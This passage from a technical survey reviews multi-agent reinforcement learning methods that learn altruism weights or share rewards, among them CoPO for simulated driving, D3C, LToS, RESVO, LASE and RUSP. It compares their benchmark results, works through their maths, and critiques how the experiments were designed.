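| Fixed distribution, mean 0 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
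| Neighbours' reward only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Average reward of all vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CoPO did best in every scene. Its lead was largest at the intersection, where the other populations rushed in and blocked the middle. In the roundabout, its lead over plain selfish learners was only about three points.

Agents can have a high success rate while driving very slowly, so Peng and colleagues also measured efficiency (successes minus failures per unit of time) and safety (the number of crashes and other critical failures in an episode). They report that CoPO did better than the other methods on both, with a substantial improvement in safety, but they published these results as normalised charts rather than as a table of crash counts.

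They also had a simple rule-based driver control some of the vehicles. When it controlled 75% of them, success in CoPO's traffic was 82.1% at the intersection and 84.7% at the tollgate, but it fell from 65.0% to 38.5% in the parking lot. At the tollgate, success in the selfish population's traffic fell from 82.9% to 40.2%. Peng and colleagues attribute CoPO's robustness to the distribution of angles. They did not test a version with one learned angle, which might have been just as robust.

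Later results are less favourable. The developers' code repository, decisionforce's *Code for Coordinated Policy Optimization*, includes a warning that performance varies a lot with changes to the simulator, and its log records new results in October 2022. metadriverse's *MetaDrive Multi-agent Environment Benchmark Results* gives success rates for a newer version of the simulator, with a sixth scene, PG Map. These figures are averages of the best result from each of eight training runs, so they are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

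| Training | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot | PG Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 66.4 | 71.9 | 4.4 | 24.0 | 17.0 | 81.8 |
| Selfish, with neighbour information | 71.0 | 70.8 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 79.6 |
| Selfish, traffic added gradually | 72.3 | 75.7 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 21.3 | 71.2 |
| CoPO | 72.8 | 79.5 | 27.2 | 47.4 | 19.5 | 83.4 |

CoPO still beat plain selfish learners everywhere, but selfish learners that started in light traffic had higher averages than CoPO at the tollgate, the bottleneck and the parking lot. Results at the tollgate and bottleneck varied so much between runs that the ranking there is uncertain. An easier start may therefore produce some of the same gains as altruism in crowded scenes. At the intersection, CoPO led plain selfish learners by 18.5 points in the original experiments and 7.6 in the new ones. Wizwand's *Multi-agent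 Navigation on Intersection environment 30 initialized agents*, a collection of benchmark results, lists a comparison from March 2026 in which CoPO's lead was 5.2 points and a newer method, COIN, beat CoPO by 13.6.

### What the variants test

The variant with a fixed distribution kept the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 0.1. It did worse than CoPO in all five scenes, which suggests that a mean above zero helps. But a mean of zero is close to selfishness, so this result does not show that learning the weight works better than choosing it well. To test that, Peng and colleagues would have needed a variant fixed at a good intermediate angle.

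The same variant also comes closest to testing the effect of variety alone. Vehicles with random angles around zero did better than plain selfish learners only at the intersection. Their tollgate figure, 60.47 with a standard deviation of 5.80, may be a copying error, since the figure for selfish learners at the intersection is 60.47 with a standard deviation of 5.79. Even if the tollgate is excluded, small random differences in weight lowered success in three of the remaining four scenes.

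Vehicles that trained only on their neighbours' reward, the equivalent of 90°, earned nothing for reaching their own destinations and almost never succeeded in the parking lot.

Training each vehicle directly on the average reward of all vehicles failed completely. Peng and colleagues explain that a vehicle cannot work out how its own actions affected an average over dozens of others. CoPO still uses this average at the upper level, where it only has to set two numbers.

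### The learned mean and spread

In every scene, the mean started at 0 and rose during training, at speeds that varied between scenes, while the standard deviation started at 0.1 and fell. Peng and colleagues published the learned values only as curves and did not state the unit. The axis for the mean runs from 0 to 0.5, and the axis for the standard deviation runs from 0.080 to 0.100.

The unit can hardly be degrees, because half a degree is almost pure selfishness. If it is radians, the means ended at 28.6° or less, and if it is a fraction of 90°, they ended at 45° or less. Either way, the vehicles gave their own reward at least as much weight as their neighbours' average. Both angles are far below the 75° of the best mixed populations in Cleanup. Traffic may need less altruism because a collision penalises both vehicles, so even a selfish driver has a reason to avoid one. But training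 started from selfishness and moved the distribution in small steps (a learning rate of 0.0001, over roughly 980 batches of experience), so the final means may also depend on the starting point and the length of training.

The spread shrank by at most about a fifth. It started narrow, at 5.7° or 9° depending on the unit, similar to the spreads McKee and colleagues used. Peng and colleagues conclude that reducing the noise in the weights improves total reward.

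This does not mean that variety was harmful, because the vehicles may have been unable to act on their different weights. As Peng and colleagues describe the algorithm, all vehicles share one policy network, whose input is what a vehicle observes around it. In the earlier test with uniform draws, the policy also received the vehicle's angle, but the description of the final method does not mention this. Without that input, vehicles with high and low angles drive the same way when they observe the same things. Their weights differ only in the training signal, where the shared network averages them.

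If φ is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, in radians, the average of cos φ is e^(−σ²/2) cos μ and the average of sin φ is e^(−σ²/2) sin μ. The policy therefore takes the step it would take if every driver had the angle μ, multiplied by e^(−σ²/2), apart from random noise and the limits that the training algorithm places on large updates. With σ at 0.1 radians, the factor is 0.995. Reducing σ makes the step slightly longer, so the meta-gradient will push σ down whenever the step improves traffic as a whole. The spread would then shrink even if real differences between drivers were useful.

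The vehicles learned to give way, queue, overtake slow vehicles and sometimes cut in. If they shared a policy that did not take their angles as input, these differences in behaviour came from the situations they were in. To test the effect of varied angles, an experiment would have to give the policy each vehicle's angle and compare the learned distribution with one in which every vehicle has the mean angle.

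### A central trainer with a chosen goal

Once trained, each vehicle drives using only its own observations. During training, however, a central program collects every vehicle's rewards, updates the one network they all use and adjusts the distribution for all of them. No vehicle can keep a lower weight for itself, so CoPO cannot show whether its weights would survive among self-interested agents. The shared reward networks of Wang and colleagues have the same limitation.

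The designer also chooses the upper-level goal. If the goal is total reward, a distribution that leaves some vehicles waiting for a long time can score as well as one that shares the delay. The chain rule would also work with a different goal, such as the reward of the worst-off vehicle, if the trainer could estimate its gradient. With CoPO, the designer therefore chooses a goal instead of a weight, and the goal is easier to state and does not have to change with every road layout.

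### Later work on social driving

The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents CoPO's learnable factor as better than both independent learning and learning with neighbour information. The 2022 results support this in five of the six scenes. But most later work on driving has either tried to recognise other drivers' orientations or assigned them, instead of learning a better distribution.

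Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Socially-Attentive Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Self-Driving System*, let preferences change within an episode. Their method identifies the vehicle that matters most to each driver at each moment, estimates social preferences from what the driver observes, and uses them to combine the two vehicles' objectives. Peng and colleagues had decided not to choose a new angle at every step because they expected this to make the training signal too noisy. Dai and colleagues report better results than their baselines, so changing preferences within an episode can evidently work when the preferences depend on the situation.

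CoPO's vehicles cannot see each other's angles. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Two-stage Based Social Preference Recognition in Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving System*, argue that vehicles are overcautious when they lack this kind of information. They first trained a policy with every vehicle's true angle visible to the others, then trained a second network to estimate the angles. The combined system drove significantly better than two leading multi-agent algorithms. Visible weights help these vehicles predict each other, but they do not affect which weights survive, as they did in the evolutionary models, because the weights here do not evolve.

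Other researchers have changed the methods used with the weight. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (2023) replaces CoPO's central coordinator with communication between vehicles. Yeh and Soo's *Toward Socially Friendly Autonomous Driving Using Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds an upper level of optimisation to a model of personal and social driving behaviour. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), which also uses MetaDrive, mixes individual and team reward with a single coefficient.

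*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone, including themselves, from a selfish driver, who cares a great deal about their own outcome. It also notes that real drivers do not know where others are going, so they can care about another driver's safety and comfort but hardly about that driver's progress towards a destination. In CoPO, such progress makes up much of the neighbours' reward. *SocialDriveGen* therefore uses separate scales for concern for oneself and for others.

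*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) analysed traffic with several levels of social value orientation, but assigned them to vehicle types. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) used two levels of learning for driving. Their upper level prepares policies to adapt quickly to new games and does not set altruism weights.

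### Individual weights over objectives

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, October 2026) used a meta-gradient to give each agent its own weights over objectives. These are not altruism weights, which would be over other agents. Two or three agents moved around a plane in tasks such as covering a set of landmarks, with one reward for doing the task and another for saving energy. All agents shared both rewards, so their interests never conflicted.

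The user sets a team preference, such as 35% for the task and 65% for energy. Each agent starts with weights close to these and uses its own weights to update its policy. The trainer then collects new experience with the updated policy, scores it by the team preference, and uses the chain rule to adjust each agent's weights. CoPO instead reuses experience from before the update. In a second version, a small network chooses new weights for each agent at every step.

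In Xia and Herrmann's example runs, the agents' altruism weights drifted apart during training. The agents shared a policy network, as in CoPO, but this network also took each agent's identifier as input, so it could learn to act differently for different agents.

Learning the weights improved results only slightly. Xia and Herrmann compared their methods with the same algorithm without learned weights, scoring each method on the quality and range of the trade-offs it found. The version that changed weights at every step scored 0.4% to 1.6% higher across four tasks, with only three runs per task. In three of the tasks, the gain was smaller than the baseline's standard deviation between runs. Xia and Herrmann also acknowledge that their tasks do not separate roles clearly enough to link an agent's weights to what it does.

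The same calculation could in principle produce individual altruism weights if an agent's own reward and the others' reward replaced task and energy. These two rewards are always the same in Xia and Herrmann's tasks, so testing this would require games in which they differ.

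## Agents that adjust their own reward sharing as they learn

In CoPO, a central trainer adjusts one distribution of weights for all vehicles. In D3C, by Gemp and colleagues, each agent adjusts how it shares its own rewards or costs as it learns. Agents start out almost entirely selfish and share more only if selfishness makes things worse for them. Later methods let the shares vary with an agent's role, its partner or the state of the game.

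### Rows and columns

D3C works with losses, the costs that an agent tries to keep low, and mixes them with a transfer matrix like the one Willis and colleagues describe. Agent i controls only row i, which divides up its own loss, but it trains on column i. In an example with three agents, agent 1's effective loss is

0.9 f₁ + 0.3 f₂ + 0.5 f₃

Agent 1 chose only the 0.9 weight on its own loss. Agent 2 chose to pass 30% of its loss to agent 1, and agent 3 chose to pass half. Agent 1 therefore counts agent 2's loss a third as much as its own and agent 3's five ninths as much, mainly because of the shares the other two chose.

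In games with losses, an agent that passes on a share of its loss makes another agent bear it, which Gemp and colleagues compare to stealing. The recipient gains information in exchange, since training on the other agent's loss lets it learn which of its own actions cause that loss. In games with rewards, the same matrix transfers rewards instead.

### From the price of anarchy to a simple rule

The goal is to lower the price of anarchy. Since it is too hard to compute for a large game, Gemp and colleagues consider only the short line between the agents' current strategies and the ones they will have after the next training step. On that line, the price of anarchy is at most

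maxᵢ { 1 + Δt · max(0, d/dt log fᵢ + ‖∇fᵢ‖² / (μ̄ fᵢ)) }

Here fᵢ is agent i's effective loss, Δt is the size of the training step, ∇fᵢ is the gradient with respect to the agent's own strategy, and μ̄ is a constant the user picks. The bound holds for small steps if losses are positive and their gradients do not change abruptly. The proof builds on Tim Roughgarden's result that the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ) if two numbers λ and μ limit how much players' choices can hurt each other. Along the short line of a single step, each agent can calculate its own λ and μ from its loss before and after the step, and the largest resulting ratio bounds the price of anarchy for the whole group.

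When μ̄ is large, the second term disappears, and the bound depends only on the fastest-growing effective loss. If every effective loss is falling, the bound is 1. Each agent can then try to reduce its own term by adjusting its row, with an optional penalty for moving away from selfishness. In the experiments, Gemp and colleagues dropped the logarithm so that losses could be negative, and replaced the second term with a constant ε. Each agent followed the gradient of max(0, dfᵢ/dt + ε).

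If ε is zero, the agent keeps the mixture while the loss falls and changes it when the loss rises. This rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that it responds to trends in the loss rather than to single outcomes.

A two-player dilemma from the same work shows which way the mixture changes. Each player picks a number x, where 0 means defecting, and the losses are

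f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² and f₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)²

Selfish players both end up at 0 and lose 1 each, but they would lose only 0.5 each if both chose 1/2. Suppose both are at 0.4 and each passes 1% of its loss to the other. Both drift towards 0, and each player's effective loss rises at a rate of 0.31. If player 1 passes on 30% instead, player 2 drifts down more slowly because it now bears more of player 1's loss. Player 1's effective loss then rises at a rate of only 0.06, so following the gradient leads player 1 to pass on more. Once both players pass on half, they move towards 1/2.

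Gemp and colleagues also tried having agents slow the rise of their original loss instead of their effective loss. This worked with two players but failed with three, five and ten.

### Learning the mixture by trial and error

To follow that gradient exactly, an agent has to differentiate through everyone else's losses. Reinforcement learning agents cannot usually do this, so they run trials:

1. The agent shifts its row slightly in a random direction.
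2. It keeps the shifted row for a random number of training steps, between 5 and 10 in Coins and Cleanup, while its policy learns from the mixed rewards.
3. It compares its average return with that of the previous trial.
4. If the return fell, it moves its original row in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves the row unchanged.

Agents still have to broadcast their rewards to each other, but they do not need to reveal their policies.

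The rule worked differently in Coins and Cleanup, where ε was 100. With such a large constant, after almost every trial an agent moves its row away from the direction it just tried, and only slightly further if its return fell. Because the directions are random, the part of each move that comes from ε averages out over many trials, but it makes the path noisy.

### Four drivers and a shortcut

In Braess's paradox, a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Gemp and colleagues used a network in which four drivers travel from S to E through either A or B. If two drivers use each route, the trip takes 65 minutes. After a shortcut opens from A to B, selfish drivers all use it and the trip takes 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

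These travel times produce both figures:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| S to A | 10 × number of cars |
| B to E | 10 × number of cars |
| A to E | 45 |
| S to B | 45 |
| A to B (shortcut) | 0 |

With two drivers on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switches from the A route to the shortcut takes 20 + 30 = 50 minutes, a gain of 15. But the switch puts a third car on the road from B to E, which delays the two drivers already on it by 10 minutes each, or 20 minutes in total. A driver will therefore stay put only if it values other drivers' minutes at more than three quarters of its own.

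Under D3C, no driver can give itself that weight directly. The other drivers have to pass parts of their delay to it, which they learn to do because their own trips are getting longer. Average travel time ended close to the 65-minute optimum, while drivers who followed only their own gradients ended at 80 minutes. On 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox, D3C drivers had shorter trips on average than selfish ones.

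### A larger dilemma, Coins and Cleanup

In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses separately how to treat each of the other nine. Each player would like to defect against all the others and have them defect against each other but not against it. D3C brought the price of anarchy down to 1 across 1,000 runs. The dilemma was mild, however, because selfish players lose 90 in total and the best possible total is 81, which gives a price of anarchy of 1.11. Gemp and colleagues describe a second version as having a price of anarchy of 10, but it only rescales the losses, and their loss functions give 1.11 there too.

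In Coins, D3C agents came close to the returns of agents trained directly on the total reward, but did not settle there. In one run, they learned to take only coins of their own colour, went back to taking each other's, and then learned to cooperate again. Both agents kept more of their own reward during the lapse. Similar swings occurred with many training settings. Noise from the large ε may play a part, but the two agents' shares moved together more than chance would predict (p = 0.018), which noise in each agent's own trials cannot explain by itself. Gemp and colleagues interpret this as a kind of reciprocity.

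In Cleanup, which had five players, D3C raised both the group's return and individual returns above those of selfish learners. Agents trained directly on the group's total always split into three who collected apples and two who cleaned the river and earned nothing. D3C agents took turns at these jobs, and all of them earned something. Gemp and colleagues show this turn-taking for three randomly chosen runs, so it is less certain how regularly it happens. In HarvestPatch, D3C also improved on selfish learning, but slowly.

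Agents trained with D3C can learn to share more with some agents than with others. In a simulated election, two parties each had two candidates, who could attack their own party colleague. Each candidate ended up assigning about 46% of its loss to itself, 46% to its colleague and 4% to each of its two rivals. The colleagues made peace with each other but kept competing with the other party.

### What joining guarantees

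D3C guarantees that sharing neither creates nor destroys reward, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent gains by taking part. An agent also cannot refuse a share of another agent's loss. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that no general mechanism can always maximize the total payoff, balance its budget, leave nobody worse off for joining and give nobody a reason to deviate. Gemp and colleagues balance the budget exactly and aim for the other three properties.

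They did prove that joining pays in their own prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that some of the ten players use D3C and the rest always defect. The losses per player follow from their formulas:

| Players using D3C | Loss of a D3C player | Loss of a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 | – |

D3C players do better than defectors, and no one gains by leaving. But this game is unusual in that members can cooperate with each other while defecting against outsiders, and outsiders lose whenever members cooperate among themselves. Neither is true in Cleanup, where anyone can eat the apples a cleaner has made possible. The result also comes from calculating where the players end up, and Gemp and colleagues did not run a similar test in Coins or Cleanup.

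### Caring about a reward and giving one away

An altruism weight changes the objective of the agent that holds it, whereas a gift of reward changes the recipient's objective. The difference disappears when every agent gives away the same share, but it matters when only one agent is altruistic or gives. In Cleanup, a lone altruist cleans the river, while a lone giver rewards another agent for cleaning it, which works only if that agent is still learning.

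The direction of sharing also affects which weights agents will learn. Gemp and colleagues tried the reverse of D3C in the prisoner's dilemma, letting each agent choose whose losses to take on. This is much closer to choosing one's own altruism weight, but it made no significant progress. Taking on another agent's loss immediately increases an agent's own, and benefits it only if the information in that loss helps it reduce its own loss quickly enough. Giving away part of a loss immediately reduces the agent's own loss and also changes the other agent's behaviour. Agents that adjust weights by their own results therefore have a much better reason to give away their losses than to take on those of others.

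LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others, 2020) relies entirely on agents giving each other reward. As Gemp and colleagues describe it, each agent has a second neural network that observes the others' actions and decides how much reward to give each of them. The agent trains this network to increase its own extrinsic reward by influencing what the recipients learn, with a penalty for giving large rewards. The reward it gives is not deducted from its own, so LIO adds reward to the game. Each agent also needs access to the others' policies and returns.

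### Sharing between neighbours

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces LToS, a method for networks in which agents interact only with their neighbours. Each agent has two policies. At every step, the upper policy sets the fraction of the agent's reward to keep and the fraction to give each neighbour, based on the current situation. These fractions sum to 1. The lower policy chooses the agent's action and is trained on the rewards the agent has after sharing.

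The upper policies are trained to raise the total reward of all agents, and training alternates between the two levels. CoPO's meta-gradient follows the effect of a weight through the next policy update. Yi and colleagues leave out that part of the calculation because it takes a lot of computation. Their lower policies take the incoming shares as input, so new shares can change behaviour immediately.

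In a small corridor version of the prisoner's dilemma, one agent at first gave its whole reward to the other. The giver then had nothing to gain from defecting, and the recipient received the combined reward of both agents. The pair soon reached an average return close to the maximum of 1, twice what selfish agents got.

A larger game, *jungle*, had 20 agents and 12 sources of food. An agent earned 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, which lost 4. In the traffic task, each agent controlled the lights at one junction, and the score was the number of red lights at which a vehicle waited per junction.

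| Method | Jungle, reward per step | Grid of 36 junctions, red lights | Shenzhen, red lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 | 19.15 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Fixed shares brought little or no benefit, so nearly all of the improvement came from letting the shares vary. This is more direct evidence for adjustable weights than a comparison with selfish agents would be, though the results come from only five runs per method. LIO scored poorly partly because it has to model each of an agent's neighbours, and in *jungle* those neighbours keep changing.

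The learned shares changed with traffic. Most junctions kept less of their own reward during the two rush periods, and least in the second, when twice as many cars arrived. Junctions at the edge of the grid also kept different amounts from those in the middle, and the differences among the inner ones grew at rush hour. A single altruism weight could not produce this pattern, because the best weight depended on place and time.

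### Shares that define a role

*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents RESVO, a method that uses reward sharing to create a division of labour. Each agent learns a function that takes its own observation and the others' actions and returns a share of its reward, between 0 and 1, for every agent, including itself. The shares do not have to sum to 1, so an agent that earns a reward of 1 could keep 0.8 and also give 0.8 to a partner. Li and colleagues chose this because several agents may have helped to produce the same reward.

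The rewards an agent receives from each member of the group, including itself, define its role, and its policy takes this role as an input. In each round of training, agents first update their policies using the rewards they have after sharing. They then play again with the new policies, and each agent adjusts its sharing function to raise its own extrinsic reward, accounting for how its gifts changed the others' behaviour. Two additional terms keep the number of distinct roles close to a chosen value and make an agent's role recognisable from its behaviour over time.

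In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate and then stopped sharing. The same happened in a game where two agents must pull a lever so that a third can leave through a door and earn a reward of 10. While the agents were learning, the lever-pullers shared rewards with the one that left, though one would expect the reverse if sharing were meant to compensate those who did the work. Once the roles had settled, sharing almost stopped. D3C and LIO needed about four times as much experience to solve this game.

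In a two-player version of Cleanup, by contrast, one agent cleaned while the other collected apples and kept rewarding the cleaner. The cleaner earned nothing from the environment, so it apparently needed continuing rewards to keep cleaning, whereas agents that shared a habit of cooperating did not.

In a version with ten players, RESVO agents earned about twice as much as LIO agents. Adding roles also improved D3C and LToS. However, the designer has to supply the number of roles. Two, three or four worked well in this game, but performance dropped when the number was much too large or too small.

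D3C and LToS agents hardly cleaned in the two-player version of Cleanup. In a small version that LIO's developers had used, by contrast, Gemp and colleagues report near-optimal results for D3C, though even their selfish agents did well there. The two versions may not be identical, but the gap suggests that implementation and training settings strongly affect these comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that D3C is also unstable because its policies do not take the current shares as an input.

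### Gifts that depend on the partner

In Kong, Huang and colleagues' *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), agents do not learn the shares by trial and error. Their method, LASE, calculates a gift from how helpful the partner has just been. For agent i in a group of N, the share of its reward that goes to agent j is

wᵢⱼ = (Q − Q̄) / [(N − 1)(Q_max − Q_min)]

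Q is the future reward agent i expects given the actions everyone actually took. Q̄ is the average reward it would expect over all the actions agent j might have taken, weighted by how likely agent i thought each one was. The denominator contains the difference in value to i between j's best and worst possible actions. If the result is negative, the gift is zero. Agent i keeps whatever it does not give away, so the group's total reward stays the same.

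Suppose there are four agents and agent i expects 10 if j cleans and 4 if it does not. If i thinks j has a 50% chance of cleaning, Q̄ is 7, and j gets (10 − 7)/(3 × 6), or about 17%, of i's reward when it cleans. If i is 90% sure that j will clean, j gets only about 3%. Oddly, the formula gives the least to the most dependable helpers, and nothing to a partner whose help is completely predictable. Kong and colleagues compare the gift to people's pleasure when someone they thought unkind helps them.

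To make this calculation, agent i has to learn what reward to expect after each combination of actions and how to predict a partner's action from an imagined version of what the partner sees. It then trains its policy on the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives.

Agents trained together cooperated about 93% of the time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They came close to the best possible total reward in a stag hunt and in a game about clearing snowdrifts, but fell short of agents trained directly on the group's total reward in Coins and Cleanup. On average, each agent gave away about 35% of its reward in Cleanup and 7% in the stag hunt, where hunters already share the catch. When the agents instead assumed that all of a partner's actions were equally likely, the share given away in Cleanup rose to 46% and performance fell only a little, so predicting partners mainly reduced how much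 agents gave away.

In Cleanup, one of the four agents did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the environment, but it received the largest gifts. Kong and colleagues report an equality score of 0.80 for LASE, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total. This score must count gifts as income, because a group of four in which one member earns nothing cannot score above 0.75. LASE is fairer by that margin only if the gifts are real transfers rather than just signals used in training.

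Kong and colleagues also tested one LASE agent with three partners that followed fixed rules. The LASE agent gave more to a partner that always cleaned than to one that always collected apples. When the three partners were selfish learners, one of them learned to clean in return for gifts, and the LASE agent collected apples. In the same situation, an agent trained on the group's total reward did all the cleaning and earned nothing, though the group's reward was about the same. An agent that gives can therefore avoid being exploited the way an unconditional altruist is, provided its partners respond to gifts.

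*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) uses a similar estimate of helpfulness, but to set how much an agent values its partner's return. Each agent, called a Reciprocator, keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed the partner in return. At each step, the Reciprocator gets an extra reward equal to this balance times its own effect on the partner's expected return.

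If a partner has raised the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, an action that raises the partner's by 1 earns a bonus of 2, and the balance then falls from 2 to 1. If the partner has done harm, the balance is negative and the Reciprocator earns a bonus for harming it in return. The balance works like an altruism weight that differs between partners and can turn into spite, whereas LASE can only reduce its gifts to zero. A Reciprocator transfers no reward and helps or punishes partners through ordinary moves in the game. Zhou and colleagues report that this was enough to steer purely selfish learners towards mutually beneficial behaviour.

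### Incentives when rewards change

A payment large enough to encourage cooperation may become too small if the rewards in the game grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, January 2026) showed this with LIO in a prisoner's dilemma. LIO agents cooperated with the original payoffs, but cooperation broke down when all payoffs were rescaled, even though the dilemma was the same. Agents with inequity aversion failed to cooperate at either scale.

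In principle, altruism weights in the linear mix and fixed fractions in a transfer matrix avoid this problem, because rescaling every reward leaves the ratio of cost to gain unchanged. LIO's incentives are absolute amounts of reward, so they have to grow with the temptation to defect.

Altmann and colleagues also have agents transfer reward to one another, but base the size of each transfer on the agents' rewards. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward and sends back the difference. With two agents, the reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

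In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its victim gets −3. A player who has been defecting against a cooperator reports 0, and the cooperator, whose average is −3, replies with −3. The defector's effective reward becomes −3 and the cooperator's becomes 0, a swap that would also happen if every payoff were ten times larger. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. If the cooperator also reports its reward, the transfer doubles and defecting becomes even worse.

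DRIVE is further from altruism than LASE or D3C. Its agents don't value a partner's reward or decide to be generous, and the exchange works more like an automatic fine with compensation. DRIVE also needs agents to report their rewards truthfully, and the theory assumes that any change in rewards affects all agents in the same way. If one agent earns more for the same behaviour, DRIVE could treat it as an exploiter because its rewards are higher.

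Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in methods based on fairness, where enforcing equal rewards can encourage defection if agents differ in what they can earn. They propose judging each agent's reward against the range it could have earned and giving agents different weights. With these changes, agents cooperated sooner in the unequal games they tested.

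## Training with random, partly hidden weights

Most of the methods described so far leave the altruism weights, or the gifts of reward, in place after training ends. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, uses the weights only during training. The method, called RUSP, draws new weights for every episode and shows the agents a noisy version of them. Baker then tests the agents in the original game, with purely selfish rewards.

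### Drawing the weights

At the start of each episode, the training system takes three steps:

1. It splits the agents into groups, with every possible set of group sizes equally likely. Three agents can form one group of three, a pair and a single, or three singles, so each of these has a probability of 1/3.
2. For each agent, it draws a number between 0 and 1 for every member of the agent's group, including the agent itself. It divides these numbers by their sum so that they add up to 1. Agents in other groups get a weight of 0.
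3. For each weight and each observer, it draws a noise level between 0 and a limit, σ_max, and adds random noise of that size to the weight. The observer sees the noisy weight and the noise level.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 form a pair and agent 3 is alone. Agent 1 draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for agent 2, while agent 2 draws 0.9 for agent 1 and 0.6 for itself. After division, the weights are:

| | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Agent 3's reward |
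|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 counts | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Agent 2 counts | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Agent 3 counts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the three agents earn extrinsic rewards of 4, 0 and 2, their effective rewards are 3, 2.4 and 2. Their social value orientations on the linear scale are 18.4°, 56.3° and 0°.

For example, agent 1 places a weight of 0.25 on agent 2's reward. Agent 1 might draw a noise level of 0.05 and see this weight as 0.27, while agent 2 might draw a noise level of 0.45, see −0.1, and know that this number is unreliable. Every agent sees all nine weights, including its own, with noise, so it can be unsure how much its training reward depends on a partner's reward and how much the partner's training reward depends on the agent's.

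### Learning to watch the partner

A learner that trains against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, learns to cooperate. If half its partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect, it learns to match its partner's behavior. But selfish learners that train together soon all defect, so they never meet a partner that reciprocates cooperation.

Random weights add the variety that was missing. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. In a single round, an agent should cooperate if it puts more than a third of its total weight on its partner's reward, a threshold that corresponds to an angle of 26.6°. Two agents are in the same group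 half the time, and when they are, an agent's random weights put it above this threshold three times out of four. An agent's weights thus favour cooperation in three eighths of cases and defection in the rest.

The noise gives agents a reason to pay attention to this variety. Baker compares them to a team given a random task. If everyone knows the task, each member can work without watching the others, but if only one member knows it, the rest have to follow that member. Similarly, an agent with a poor view of the weights can learn from the behaviour of a partner with a better view, because a partner that cooperates is more likely to be in its group.

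Uncertainty is usually considered an obstacle to cooperation. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) lists it among the prominent factors that can undermine cooperation, and distinguishes uncertainty about other agents' behaviour from uncertainty about the resources an environment will provide. Baker instead adds uncertainty about preferences, and does so only during training.

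Training covers the original game, because some episodes put every agent in a group of its own and some noise levels are close to zero. To test the agents, Baker gives each one a weight of 1 on its own reward and 0 on all others, with no noise.

It is less obvious why an agent that knows it is selfish would keep cooperating. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), raised this question in a review of the paper. One possible answer, which the referee also suggested, is that the agent cannot see how certain its partner is. The partner may not know whether the two are in the same group, and may respond well to good treatment.

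Reciprocity also benefits selfish players. Episodes have a 10% chance of ending after each round, so they last ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a selfish player that always cooperates earns about 20, while one that always defects earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Two selfish players who both reciprocate gain nothing by stopping, so the behaviour can continue without the weights that helped them find it.

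Baker cites a precedent from economics, a 1982 paper in which David Kreps and three colleagues showed that rational players will often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma of known length if they think their partner might be playing tit-for-tat or might prefer cooperation. In most of Baker's environments, agents also did better when they were given accurate selfish weights but told that the noise was at its maximum, which suggests that some of their cooperation depended on uncertainty about the weights.

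### Reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma

Baker trained ten sets of agents for each setting and tested them in games of exactly ten rounds. Selfish learners always ended up defecting. RUSP agents learned to cooperate with each other, and did so sooner when the noise limit was higher. They also responded to their partner's behavior, defecting more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

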